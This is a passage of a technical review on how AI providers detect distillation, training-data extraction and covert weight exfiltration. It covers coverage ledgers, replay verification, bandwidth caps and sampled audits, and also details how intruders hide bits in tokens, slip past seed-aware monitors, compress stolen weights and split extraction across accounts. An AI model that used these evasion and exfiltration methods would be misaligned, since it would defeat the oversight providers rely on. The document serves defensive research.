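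Anthropic's reports are much more specific than the advisory's summary, and details such as a second pool of accounts quickly taking over after a ban would be odd to invent. The reports are therefore decent evidence that large campaigns use thousands of accounts. But readers can't learn much from them about how well detection works, because they cover only campaigns that Anthropic found and don't include the number of legitimate customers its linking methods flagged by mistake.

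### The privacy cost of pooling across users

Pooling by server requires very little information about users. The provider replays a random sample of responses and needs to know which machine produced each one, but not who asked for it. Linking accounts is much more intrusive, because the provider must keep payment details, network addresses and times of use, and compare them across all customers, nearly all of whom are innocent.

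Liu and colleagues warn that monitoring queries raises privacy concerns even when the detector uses only their text. They recommend limits on what the provider stores and for how long, human review before the provider acts against anyone, and a way for users to appeal. Most pooling rules need only the scores or a running total, so the provider can delete the text after scoring it, but then it has no text to examine when an alarm goes off. Some business customers also pay for services that retain no data, and Anthropic describes a platform that used such a service to hide what its users were asking.

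Investigating an alarm can expose data about people who never dealt with the provider. The requests that Anthropic says Xiaomi passed to Claude contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users, in at least a dozen languages. In the traffic Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, investigators found footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, which a user had uploaded to track one person. Sharing data between providers, as the US agencies recommend, would expose such material to more companies unless they exchanged only account identifiers and scores.

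## Pooling signs that training data are being extracted

The monitors for distillation examine what users ask. To catch someone extracting training text, a provider can also check the responses for matches, because it has the text it trained on. Replay does not flag responses that contain extracted text.

A model can memorise far more text than anyone manages to extract from it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) sampled several hundred billion tokens from an open model, GPT-Neo 6B, but recovered only 35% of the passages that earlier researchers had shown the model had memorised.

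### From short snippets to whole books

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about 600 training sequences from GPT-2 and confirmed them by hand with web searches. Nasr and colleagues automated that check by matching outputs against 9 terabytes of web text. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages from ChatGPT for $200, the longest over 4,000 characters.

In experiments in 2025, Ahmed and colleagues recovered much longer passages. The table shows their best runs on the first Harry Potter novel. The last column assumes the book has 77,000 words.

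| Model | Share recovered | Requests | Cost | Longest passage (words) | Words recovered per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 | About 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 | About 350 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 | About 1,040 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | 821 | About 100 |

The request counts leave out 258 failed or preliminary attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1, which at first refused. Gemini and Grok complied immediately. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced is about 3,700 words.

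In each of these four runs, requests returned an average of at least 100 words of the book, so a monitor that flagged any response with more than 50 matching words should have detected all four almost immediately. Pooling matters if the attacker extracts the text in smaller pieces, or if too many responses to honest users also exceed the 50-word limit.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further on their own examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested them on 81 copyrighted books, sampling 100 responses for every excerpt of 300 to 500 words. The longest verbatim passage in a single response exceeded 460 words. They also pooled all the responses for each book and measured the share of its words that fell within at least one match. This share reached 85% to 90% for some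 books.

The coverage figures are controversial because they count matches as short as five words. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that five-word matches are often coincidences and that researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper, who co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues, also objects that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, and that a model could reassemble short phrases from those summaries.

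The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* breaks down the matches by length. When the test book was by a different author from the fine-tuning books, average coverage was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or under 3% of the average book, were in matches of 50 words or more. But for GPT-4o on the children's novel *Coraline*, matches of that length covered 68.9% of the book. The long matches are strong evidence of memorisation, while the overall coverage figures are probably too high by an unknown amount.

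### Scoring one response against the corpus

The simplest suspicion score is the length of the longest string a response shares with the training corpus. Nasr and colleagues computed it with a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the corpus that allows fast searches for strings of any length. They counted a match of at least 50 tokens as extraction. Apart from quotations, they had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens in news articles written after the training data, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

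A method that needs less computation splits each response into overlapping sequences of $n$ tokens, called n-grams, and looks them up in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports one that isn't there. With $n = 20$, a 40-token match produces 21 hits in a row. The score can be the number of hits or the length of the longest unbroken run of hits. The same table can block text during generation, but *SCOPE* (2025) notes that paraphrases and minor edits can get past it.

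Near-verbatim scores allow for small edits. Ahmed and colleagues first find exact matches, then join those at most two words apart and discard anything shorter than 20 words. In a second pass, they join matches up to ten words apart and keep only passages of at least 100 words. They count each part of the book once, however often the model repeats it.

Membership-inference scores use how well a model predicts a text to estimate whether the text was in its training data. They are less useful to a provider, which can usually check the training data directly, and they are weak when false alarms have to be rare. In image-classification tests in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023), a standard attack of this type identified only 2.6% of training examples at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. A provider might still use such a score to find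 memorised text that its index has missed. Unusually low cross-entropy would then be suspicious, whereas the perplexity filter against weight theft flags high values.

Before using any of these scores, the provider has to exclude text that the user supplied or that the model has just fetched from a web page. For example, someone who pastes in a chapter and asks for corrections will get most of the chapter back without extracting any training data.

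### How often honest responses match

Benign outputs often contain passages that match text on the web. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave ordinary writing tasks to models from four companies and compared the responses with 10 terabytes of web text. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the generated text was part of a match at least 50 characters long, or roughly eight words. They found similar rates in two public collections of real conversations.

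The rate depended heavily on the task. Explanatory writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia entries averaged over 27%. Much of this overlap is stock phrasing. News articles about events in the training data overlapped almost twice as much as articles about later events, which suggests that about half of the overlap would have occurred even if the model had never read about the event.

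Long matches are much rarer. About 2.5% of responses contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. For a provider that sends 10 million responses a day, that would be about 250,000 and 1,000 responses. A limit of 50 words is about 300 characters, so an alarm for every response over the limit would go off between 1,000 and 250,000 times a day even without an attack.

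These rates come from models released in 2024, and the web text ended in March 2022, so the true overlap with the models' training data was probably higher. In a more recent test on novels, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, to write excerpts in the style of the 81 books' authors, and no match exceeded 26 words. Customers who ask for pastiche should therefore rarely cause long matches.

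### The same scores from a whole book and one quotation

If a provider blocks any response that contains more than 50 consecutive words from a book, an attacker can still rebuild a 100,000-word book by obtaining 2,500 different 40-word passages. By contrast, 2,500 responses that all contain the same famous 40-word quotation would reveal only those 40 words.

| Measure | 2,500 different passages | One quotation 2,500 times |
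|---|---|---|
| Longest match in any response | 40 words | 40 words |
| Mean and 90th percentile of longest matches | 40 words | 40 words |
| Sum of matched words | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Distinct words covered | 100,000 | 40 |

The two sets of scores are identical, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish them, whether it uses the mean, a percentile or Higher Criticism. Distinguishing them requires knowing which words matched, and the monitor discards that information when it reduces a response to a match length.

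Nasr and colleagues faced the same problem when they measured memorisation. A model that repeated one training passage thousands of times would appear to leak a lot of training data while revealing almost none, so they also counted distinct 50-token strings. In their attack on ChatGPT, over 93% of the memorised strings appeared only once.

The provider should therefore pool the distinct text covered. For a source $b$ with $L_b$ words, let $I_j$ be the set of word positions in $b$ that response $j$ matches. The coverage of $b$ by a user or group $u$ is

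$$C(b,u)=\frac{1}{L_b}\left|\bigcup_{j\,\in\,u} I_j\right|,$$

where the union counts every position once. Coverage is 100% for the first attacker and 0.04% for the quotation. Software licences and other boilerplate are also less of a problem, because a licence of a few hundred words can never cover more than a few hundred words.

No published monitor appears to pool coverage this way. The monitors that *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes look for unusual queries or estimate how much each query reveals about the model, and Khilar pools shifts in topic across accounts. The coverage monitor proposed here is inferred from how researchers measure extraction after the fact, and nobody has tested it on live traffic.

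### What the ledger has to store

To compute coverage, the provider needs a ledger with one entry per match, listing the account, the source, the first and last matching positions, and the time. The provider doesn't need to store the prompt or the rest of the response. At 24 bytes an entry, 250,000 matches a day would take up 6 megabytes, or about 2 gigabytes a year.

The index is much larger. Nasr and colleagues built a 45-terabyte suffix array for 9 terabytes of text, and they had to split it into 32 parts so that each would fit in memory. At the same ratio, a provider that protected only a million books, or about 600 gigabytes of text, would need a 3-terabyte index. A Bloom filter for those books would need only about 120 gigabytes with a 1% false-match rate, but it can't identify which book matched or where. The provider could use the filter as a quick first check, then use the suffix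 array to locate the matches for the few responses it flags.

Many texts exist in several copies. The ledger has to treat all editions of a novel as one source, or an attack could be split among them. A passage that appears both in a novel and on a thousand quotation websites should probably be assigned to the novel, with a low weight because so many people quote it.

At least one provider, Google, already identifies the source of some matches while serving responses. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty response with a notice that gave a book's title and the start and end of a match. It is not publicly known whether Google adds up these matches over time.

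### Overlapping, edited and paraphrased matches

Overlaps make extraction slower than the example suggests. An attacker who can't choose which passages the model reproduces will get many of them more than once. If $n$ passages of 40 words come from random places in a 100,000-word book, the expected coverage is about

$$1-e^{-40n/100{,}000}.$$

After 2,500 passages, 63% of the book has been extracted, and reaching 99% takes about 11,500 passages. By then the matched words add up to 460,000, more than four times the length of the book, so a monitor that used this sum would overstate the loss. The union of the matches gives the right figure because it counts repeated text only once.

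A single changed word can split a 40-word match into two matches of about 20 words. A change every ten words leaves no match longer than nine, so an exact search with a 20-word minimum would find nothing. The joining rule of Ahmed and colleagues rejoins such fragments, but it can't be used unchanged because it requires the matches to be close together in the model's output as well as in the book. Isolated 40-word passages surrounded by other text would fail that test. The procedure would then discard them for being shorter than 100 words and give the attacker in the example a score of zero. The ledger should join the fragments within each response, then combine the results by their position in the book, whatever order they arrived in.

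Lowering the minimum match length records more of the attack but also more coincidences, which accumulate when the provider pools a lot of text. Using five-word matches, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found an average coverage of 0.9% when they compared a book with one unrelated book, and 11.1% when they compared it with a fine-tuned model's 100 sets of responses about an unrelated book. At that minimum length, a busy service's ledger would gradually fill with ordinary phrases.

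Cooper accepts that short matches could in principle add up to valid evidence, provided researchers run the same procedure on text the model can't have memorised. A provider could do this with books published after training ended. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets its thresholds from such control texts. Some of them turned out to be in the training data, and removing them raised the measured rate of memorisation from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate the paper could certify. Contaminated controls would likewise make a coverage monitor flag too few cases of extraction.

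Full paraphrase defeats all of these methods. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) notes that measures based on shared word sequences may treat a paraphrase as new text, and proposes comparing meanings instead. A provider could pool semantic matches too, but the false-alarm rate would probably be unmanageable, because ordinary requests, such as one for a study guide, can also cover the plot of an entire novel. An attacker who settles for a paraphrase also loses the exact wording, which is most of a novel's value but may not matter for a technical manual.

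### One reader, one group and the whole service

Coverage by one account is the easiest case. An account that has received half of a novel in small pieces is very unusual, whatever its average score. But nobody has published how coverage is distributed across benign accounts, so there is no evidence for any threshold. A scholar writing about one novel might well quote several thousand words of it. Researchers could easily get a first estimate by computing coverage on the public conversation logs that Aerni and colleagues used.

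If the attacker divides the book among 50 accounts, each covers only 2%. The provider can combine the passages from accounts linked by payment records or timing, which brings the coverage back to 100%. A class of 50 students who each quote 2% of an assigned book would cover about 64% of it if they chose passages at random, and much less in practice, because students tend to quote the same famous scenes. A lack of overlap between accounts is therefore also evidence that they are dividing the work.

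High coverage across the whole service is very weak evidence of extraction. Ten thousand readers who each quote one random 40-word passage would together cover 98% of a book. The provider can use the service-wide record to learn which passages people commonly quote, and give more weight to an account or group that covers passages hardly anyone else has received.

One provider's ledger may also record only part of an attack. The three models in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* had memorised largely the same parts of the same books, so an attacker could extract a different third of a novel from each company's model.

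A provider that limits what each response can reveal still needs to combine outputs. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) analyses a scheme that draws $n$ drafts from a model never trained on the protected works and sends one of them. Choosing among the drafts can make any text at most $n$ times as likely as it would be from the model alone. Over $m$ queries, the guarantee weakens to a factor of $n^m$. With 64 drafts per query, it offers no protection for a typical 50-token passage after 38 queries if the passage can leak piece by piece. A provider that can't trust the component choosing the drafts would have to apply that query limit to every set of users who might combine their transcripts, which is in effect the whole service. Vijayavallabh concedes that few public services would accept this.

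High coverage doesn't prove theft, since the account could belong to a researcher or to an author checking whether a model has memorised their novel. The summaries in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* came from the books themselves, so anyone who repeated the experiment would already own the books. Cooper estimates that the experiment cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 per book, and yielded scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without the original.

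### What a filter gives away

A filter that blocks training text can leak information about that text. If the filter is exact, anything that gets through is not in its index of training text, so an attacker can learn what is in the index by finding out what the filter blocks. Debenedetti and colleagues used this effect to infer that GitHub had last collected training data for its coding assistant, Copilot, around October 2021.

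They also simulated a much more serious leak. They added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter of an open model that had never trained on them, then recovered about 90% of the keys by observing what the filter blocked. This took an average of roughly 340,000 queries. Training the model with differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of any one training example, would not have helped, because the filter leaks the keys independently of the model.

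Pooling across users creates another leak. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence for image classifiers that rejects a query if it resembles an earlier one from any user. By submitting images and seeing which ones the system rejected, they identified without error which of 2,000 images other users had sent. A shared coverage ledger would have the same weakness if it blocked a passage because someone else had already received the preceding passage.

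These are good reasons not to let the ledger block anything automatically. If it only alerts an analyst, and responses stay the same whatever it contains, users can't infer its contents from an individual response. The provider can also index books it never trained on, so that a reaction to a passage doesn't reveal whether the book was in the training data. Gemini's notices, by contrast, told users which book had matched, and Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues took them as a sign that Google keeps copies of those books in its serving systems.

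Private keys and personal details shouldn't be in the index. Coverage is the wrong measure for them, because a single match can reveal a whole phone number. Nasr and colleagues recovered personal details of dozens of people from ChatGPT. The provider would do better to remove such data before training.

The ledger is sensitive too, since it records which books each customer has been quoting. A provider can delete old entries, but this also erases the earlier evidence against an attacker who works slowly enough. The provider also can't keep every reaction secret, because an attacker will notice when an account is suspended. A suspension reveals far less than a filter that answers every query, since each account yields only one signal.

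## How much can still leak without an alarm

Every pooling rule depends on a guess about how the attacker spreads out the exfiltration. Rinberg and colleagues avoid this guess by calculating the most data anyone could send, by any method, in responses that a verifier would accept. If that amount is small, an intruder on an inference server must either leak slowly or get caught.

### The exfiltration game

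Cryptographers often define security as a game that an adversary should almost never win. Here, a referee draws a random string of $n$ bits and a random sampling seed. The adversary consists of a sender inside the data centre and a receiver outside, who can agree on any code beforehand. The sender sees the string and the seed and writes a response. A warden, which represents the provider's monitor, checks the response against the seed. If the warden flags it, the adversary loses. Otherwise, the receiver reads the response, and the adversary wins if the receiver names the whole string correctly.

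The string represents a piece of the model's weights. The receiver could guess it correctly with probability $2^{-n}$, so the definition counts only success above that rate. A monitoring policy is $(\alpha,\varepsilon)$-exfiltration secure if it flags an honest response with probability at most $\alpha$ and no adversary wins with probability greater than $2^{-n}+\varepsilon$.

The game leaves out side channels such as timing. It also fixes the prompt, so a limit that holds for one prompt may not hold for another.

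### What the theorems assume about the seed

Rinberg and colleagues prove three limits. The most general one holds even if both the sender and the receiver know the seed. With the seed fixed, only rounding noise is random, so each possible response has a definite probability under honest serving. If the warden flags every response of $\ell$ tokens whose probability is below $2^{-r\ell}$, at most $2^{r\ell}$ responses can pass, because probabilities add up to at most 1. Choosing among them conveys at most $r\ell$ bits. If $r$ is 0.1, an unflagged 500-token response can carry at most 50 bits, and the chance of getting a random 60-bit string through is at most about one in 1,000.

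The argument holds for any code and any amount of computing power. Known steganographic methods can probably get close to the limit, so the limit is unlikely to overstate by much how much can leak. But the theorem's guarantee about false alarms is useless in practice, because its formula allows a false-alarm rate of 100% at any threshold strict enough to restrict the sender. The provider therefore has to measure the real rate.

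The other two limits assume the receiver does not know the seed. They also use a simplified picture of replay, in which a fraction $p$ of positions are branching points with $q$ acceptable tokens, and every other position has exactly one. Rinberg and colleagues suggest $p = 2\%$ and $q = 2$ as rough values.

| Does the receiver know the seed? | Further conditions | Limit in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
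| Yes | None beyond trusted logs and no side channels | $r$, set by the warden's threshold |
| No | Each token's random numbers depend on the text so far, and the server has little time to search | Slightly above 0.02 |
| No | The server must commit to each token before it gets the random numbers for the next | About 0.0003 |

The limit of 0.02 corresponds to one bit at each branching point. A server with unlimited time could try many continuations and keep the one with the most branching points. The provider prevents this by requiring the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed.

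A server that must commit to each token before generating the next can't see the branching points in advance, so it can't design a code around them. About one token in fifty carries part of the message and the others look random, and the receiver doesn't know which tokens carry the message.

The table's figure of 0.0003 corrects an apparent error in the paper. For these values, the printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token, far above the limit for a server that can search ahead. The formula assumes that a forced token is nearly always the opposite of the one the sender wanted, which a receiver could undo by reversing the tokens. The table's figure assumes instead that forced tokens are random.

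Withholding the seed from the receiver therefore helps, but only if the seed is longer than the response. Otherwise, the sender could include the seed in the message.

### Counting the tokens a verifier would accept

To measure the limit on real models, Rinberg and colleagues count the acceptable tokens at each position. Let $A_t$ be the set of tokens at position $t$ whose likelihood score passes the threshold. An undetected sender can convey at most

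$$\log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits at position } t, \qquad \sum_t \log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits in the whole response.}$$

A token position can carry zero bits if the verifier accepts only one token there, one bit if it accepts two, and three bits if it accepts eight. In the earlier example with "sat", "lay" and "ran", a threshold of −5 accepts "sat" and "lay" if $\sigma$ is 0.1, so the position can carry one bit. If $\sigma$ is 1, all three pass and the position can carry 1.58 bits. A verifier that tolerates more rounding noise can therefore let more hidden bits through.

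The three-tier rule adds bits to the leakage estimate for each token that fails the threshold. With a rank cutoff of 8, a suspicious token adds three bits. A dangerous token could be any token in the vocabulary, so it adds about 17 bits.

The experiment tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with responses of up to 500 tokens. It did not simulate an attack because the measure applies to every possible attack. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the maximum information could leak at a false-positive rate below 0.01%. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as slowing an intruder by a factor of more than 200. Results were only slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

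The false-positive rate is the share of honest tokens that the rule classifies as dangerous. Up to 0.5% of tokens could also be classified as suspicious. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, about 5% of honest 500-token responses would contain a dangerous token. That is too many for a provider to investigate, but the provider could hold back the flagged responses and generate them again. The limit holds strictly only if the provider checks every response before releasing it. If the provider checks only a sample afterwards, an intruder willing to risk getting caught can send anything in the responses that nobody checks.

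The factor of 200 also depends on a generous baseline of about 17 bits per token, the maximum for an intruder who sends random tokens, which a simple perplexity filter would catch. Replay cuts that to half a percent, or about 0.086 bits per token. In Karvonen and colleagues' measurements, honest text from Llama 3.1 8B has a natural unpredictability of about 0.7 bits per token, and an intruder who wants plausible text can't send much more than that. Against such an intruder, replay reduces the leak by a factor of roughly eight.

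### Clustered branching points and chosen prompts

The two theorems about an unknown seed assume that branching points occur independently, but mismatches on real servers cluster. Suppose a tenth of responses have branching points at 11% of positions and the rest at 1%. The average is still 2%, but an intruder who could hide data only in the first group would send 5.5 times as much per token as that average implies. Counting acceptable tokens directly does not require independence, although a few responses may still be able to carry much more hidden data than an average over many responses suggests.

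An intruder could gain even more by choosing the prompts, which an accomplice with an ordinary account can do freely. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) reports slowdowns of 146 to 254 times on ordinary prompts across six models, but only 60 to 118 times on prompts chosen by an attacker. The published factor of 200 therefore reflects typical traffic, and providers should not treat it as a worst case.

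Other assumptions exaggerate the danger. To decode the message at the full rate, the receiver needs nearly exact token probabilities for every response, which usually requires already having a copy of the model. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this is possible if the intruder first steals or distils a smaller model and then uses it to decode a larger one. They also suggest reducing how much can leak by having an honest server use a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, to choose among plausible tokens.

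### Capping the bandwidth

A provider can also limit theft by capping how much data leaves the data centre, without examining any tokens. Ryan Greenblatt described this approach in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Model weights are far larger than most stolen files, while text is small and compresses well. If a physical link can carry only 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder who controls every computer behind it still needs at least ten days to send a terabyte.

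Greenblatt hoped that a model's total lifetime output might take up less space than its weights. In his example, a future GPT-6 has 100 terabytes of weights and writes a short book for every person on Earth, or about $8\times10^{14}$ tokens in total. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up only 10 terabytes. He gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

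More recent traffic estimates make it doubtful that a cap on outgoing data could prevent weight theft altogether. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 terabyte. Commenters on the post put both figures at 1 to 10 terabytes, counting traffic for a single data centre. At 1 terabyte a day, a year's output is 365 times the size of a 1-terabyte model, and even tenfold compression would leave it about 36 times as large. A cap can still delay theft, and it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

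In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" with Claude Opus 4. These controls can block outgoing traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests theft. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits low enough that stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, but it did not publish the limits.

A cap can't be lower than what customers need, so a tighter cap requires smaller responses. In Greenblatt's design, a weak model whose theft the provider could tolerate runs both inside and outside the protected area. The inner copy predicts each token of the strong model's response, and the system sends only enough bits to correct the predictions. The outer copy makes the same predictions and applies the corrections to rebuild the text. Prompts don't count towards the cap because they travel inwards,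 and the strong model's private reasoning can stay inside.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) halved the compressed size of chatbot responses, from 18% to 9% of the original, by using small add-ons trained for particular subjects. On maths and coding questions, they got the size down to about 3% by asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible and then compressing the result.

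Their most extreme method works like the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. A large model, Claude Opus, answers them, and the small model revises its draft. The large model can reproduce the questions by running its own copy of the small one, so only ten bits have to leave the protected area, compared with about 18,000 bits for a typical Opus answer to a competition maths problem.

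| Method | Size compared with the original | Least time to send 1 TB through the cap |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1 day |
| Exact compression with specialised add-ons | About 9% | 11 days |
| Short rewrite, then compression | About 3% | 33 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06% to 0.4% | 250 days to 4.6 years |

The times assume that customers need 1 terabyte of uncompressed text a day and that every response compresses equally well. The last row is far from practical use. Of the problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus got right, the ten answers fixed 23% to 72% on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. Much of the gain came from the questions themselves. On a set of school maths problems, Haiku fixed 19% when it answered its own questions and 23% when Opus answered them.

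An intruder could rarely use the whole cap, because customers would notice if a service stopped answering for a day. The intruder has to leave most of the bandwidth to real responses or finish before anyone can react. The cap is mainly useful against quick, obvious theft, and replay is the defense against theft that is slow and hidden.

### Auditing a random sample

Replaying every message may take too much compute, but the provider can replay a random sample. A service that produces 1 terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages. If 1% of them carry hidden data, a random sample of 0.02%, or 100,000 messages, will include 1,000 that do, on average. Replay is roughly 3 to 10 times as fast as generation, so at this sampling rate one verification processor could serve 15,000 to 50,000 inference processors.

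Sampling works best when each malicious message is easy to recognise. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one. In its design, inspectors would check whether a data centre had reported its work truthfully by replaying some of that work, and each replay either matches the record or doesn't.

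Faint evidence is much harder to find in a sample than in the full set of messages. Replaying a fraction $f$ of the messages multiplies the z-value of the mean by $\sqrt f$. Suppose each malicious message raises its suspicion score by half a standard deviation. Replaying all 500 million messages gives a z-value of 112, but replaying the sample of 100,000 gives only 1.6. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a test on that sample would catch the attack about 23% of the time.

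Sampling also delays a sequential monitor. In tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, one attack on Qwen3-32B set off an alarm after a median of 85 responses, by which time about 1,000 bits had leaked. If the provider replayed only 0.02% of responses, the server would send about 425,000 before the monitor had seen 85, and the leak would grow to about 5 million bits, or 600 kilobytes. That is enough to hold many passwords, though it is a tiny fraction of a terabyte of weights.

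The provider has to keep its choice of messages secret because an intruder who knew it could serve those messages honestly and use the other 99.98% freely. The provider should also choose them only after the log entry is final. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) shows why, using a system that proves randomly chosen parts of a model's computation. If the selection depends only on a record that the server writes, a dishonest server can keep rewriting the record until the selection misses the false part. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2.

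Their remedy is to accept one record per request and then draw the sample with fresh randomness from outside the server. Even then, a small sample is unlikely to catch a single fault. In their test on a 70-billion-parameter model, the system checked three of 161 eligible parts at random, so if one part was false, it had a 1.9% chance of checking that part. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault.

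### From bits per token to time

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the e-process of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues missed the seed-aware intruder at all three leak rates they tested. At the middle rate, 0.0165 bits per token, a 1-terabyte model of $8\times10^{12}$ bits would need

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}}{0.0165}\approx 4.8\times10^{14}\text{ tokens}.$$

At 4 bytes per token, a service that produces 1 terabyte of text a day outputs $2.5\times10^{11}$ tokens a day, so the theft would take about 5.3 years. Leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key would take only about 15,500 tokens.

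| What limits the intruder | Bits per token | Time for 1 TB of weights | Tokens for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; any token can leave | 17 | 2 days | 15 |
| The text must look plausible | 0.7 | 46 days | 370 |
| The replay limit of 0.5% | 0.086 | 1 year | 3,000 |
| The e-process, at a rate it missed | 0.0165 | 5.3 years | 15,500 |

The last row is an extrapolation, because each test stream had only 250 responses, which would carry about 1,150 bits at this rate. A longer run or a better-calibrated monitor might have caught the attack. But the same monitor also missed an attack on this model at a rate of 0.0304, which would shorten the theft to 2.9 years.

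Thieves can also compress the weights so that there is less to send. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that thieves can compress weights much further than providers normally do, because they can repair the damage afterwards with more training. The team achieved 16-fold compression on a small model with little loss of quality, and argue that 100-fold may be possible on larger ones. Compressing 16-fold would cut the 5.3 years to four months, and 100-fold would cut it to 19 days. The actual reduction may be smaller, since providers often serve models already compressed two- to fourfold.

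Brown and colleagues also model detection as a fixed chance per day. If that chance is 1%, an intruder has almost no chance of going undetected for 5.3 years, a 30% chance for four months, and an 82% chance for 19 days. A monitor that accumulates evidence would do better than this against a long theft, because its daily chance of raising an alarm can grow with time.

All these times assume that the intruder controls every server and that accomplices receive everything the service writes, but most responses go to unrelated customers. If accomplices received 1% of the traffic, the 5.3 years would become 530. Accomplices would also have to pay for the tokens. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per million, $4.8\times10^{14}$ tokens would cost $480 million, or $30 million after 16-fold compression. The provider can also make slow theft harder by regularly reordering the model's neurons in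 ways that leave its answers unchanged, as Redwood Research suggests. Pieces stolen on different days would then not fit together unless the intruder also tracked the reordering.

None of this protects a cryptographic key. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 15,500 tokens is about 55 responses of average length, which one accomplice could collect in an afternoon for a few cents. A provider that replayed 0.02% of its traffic would have a 99% chance of checking none of them. It would do better to keep such keys off its inference servers or replace them often.

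## Tests against attackers who adapt to the monitor

The limits on leaks through an inference server hold for any method of hiding data, because replay determines nearly every token. Distillation through user accounts has no similar limit, because customers choose their own queries. The best a provider can do there is test its monitor against attackers who know about it and change their behaviour. These tests are easy to get wrong, and a badly designed one can make a weak monitor look excellent.

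### What a fair test has to fix

Researchers testing a monitor have to state what the attacker knows. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caught every intruder who could not see the sampling seed, but on two of their four models they caught almost none of those who could. The attacker's knowledge matters just as much in distillation. In one of Khilar's tests, an attacker who knew which statistic the monitor computed cut the monitor's weekly detection rate from 80% to 31%.

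Tests must use an alarm threshold that the provider could have set in advance. Researchers sometimes use the test data to pick the threshold that gives exactly 1% false alarms. Khilar labels such results "oracle" results, because they show only how well a score ranks attacks above benign traffic. A threshold set before deployment can produce far more false alarms. The maximum mean discrepancy test of Liu and colleagues flagged 0.3% of benign windows drawn at random from fixed datasets. When Khilar ran the same kind of test on successive weeks of real chat, with a threshold from earlier weeks and a target of 1%, it flagged 11.6%.

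The test also needs enough independent data. Khilar drew 40 benign windows from each of 24 weeks, and one detector raised no false alarm in any of the 960. If the windows were independent, the true false-alarm rate would almost certainly be below 0.3%. But windows from the same week share users and topics, so the test has only 24 independent observations, and the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

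Finally, the test should measure what the attacker has gained by the time of the first alarm, since an attacker may learn little from an attack that goes undetected, or may succeed before the alarm is raised. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) scores adaptive attacks on how capable the copied model is and how closely it resembles the original, as well as on how well the attacks evade detection, because changes that weaken the signal used to detect an attack may also remove information the attacker needs.

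### Fifty colluding accounts in real chat logs

Khilar tries to meet all of these conditions in a study of distributed distillation. The provider sees only the queries and which account sent each one, with no payment, network or device data to link the accounts. Once a week, it must decide whether some group of accounts is working together, with false alarms in no more than 1% of benign weeks.

The benign traffic came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For development, Khilar used about a million user messages from 56 weeks in 2023 and 2024, treating each anonymised network address as an account. Each window covered one week and included 64 to 364 accounts with at least 10 queries each. In the attack tests, 50 colluding accounts replaced 50 benign ones. The colluding accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, which was typical for that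 week's users.

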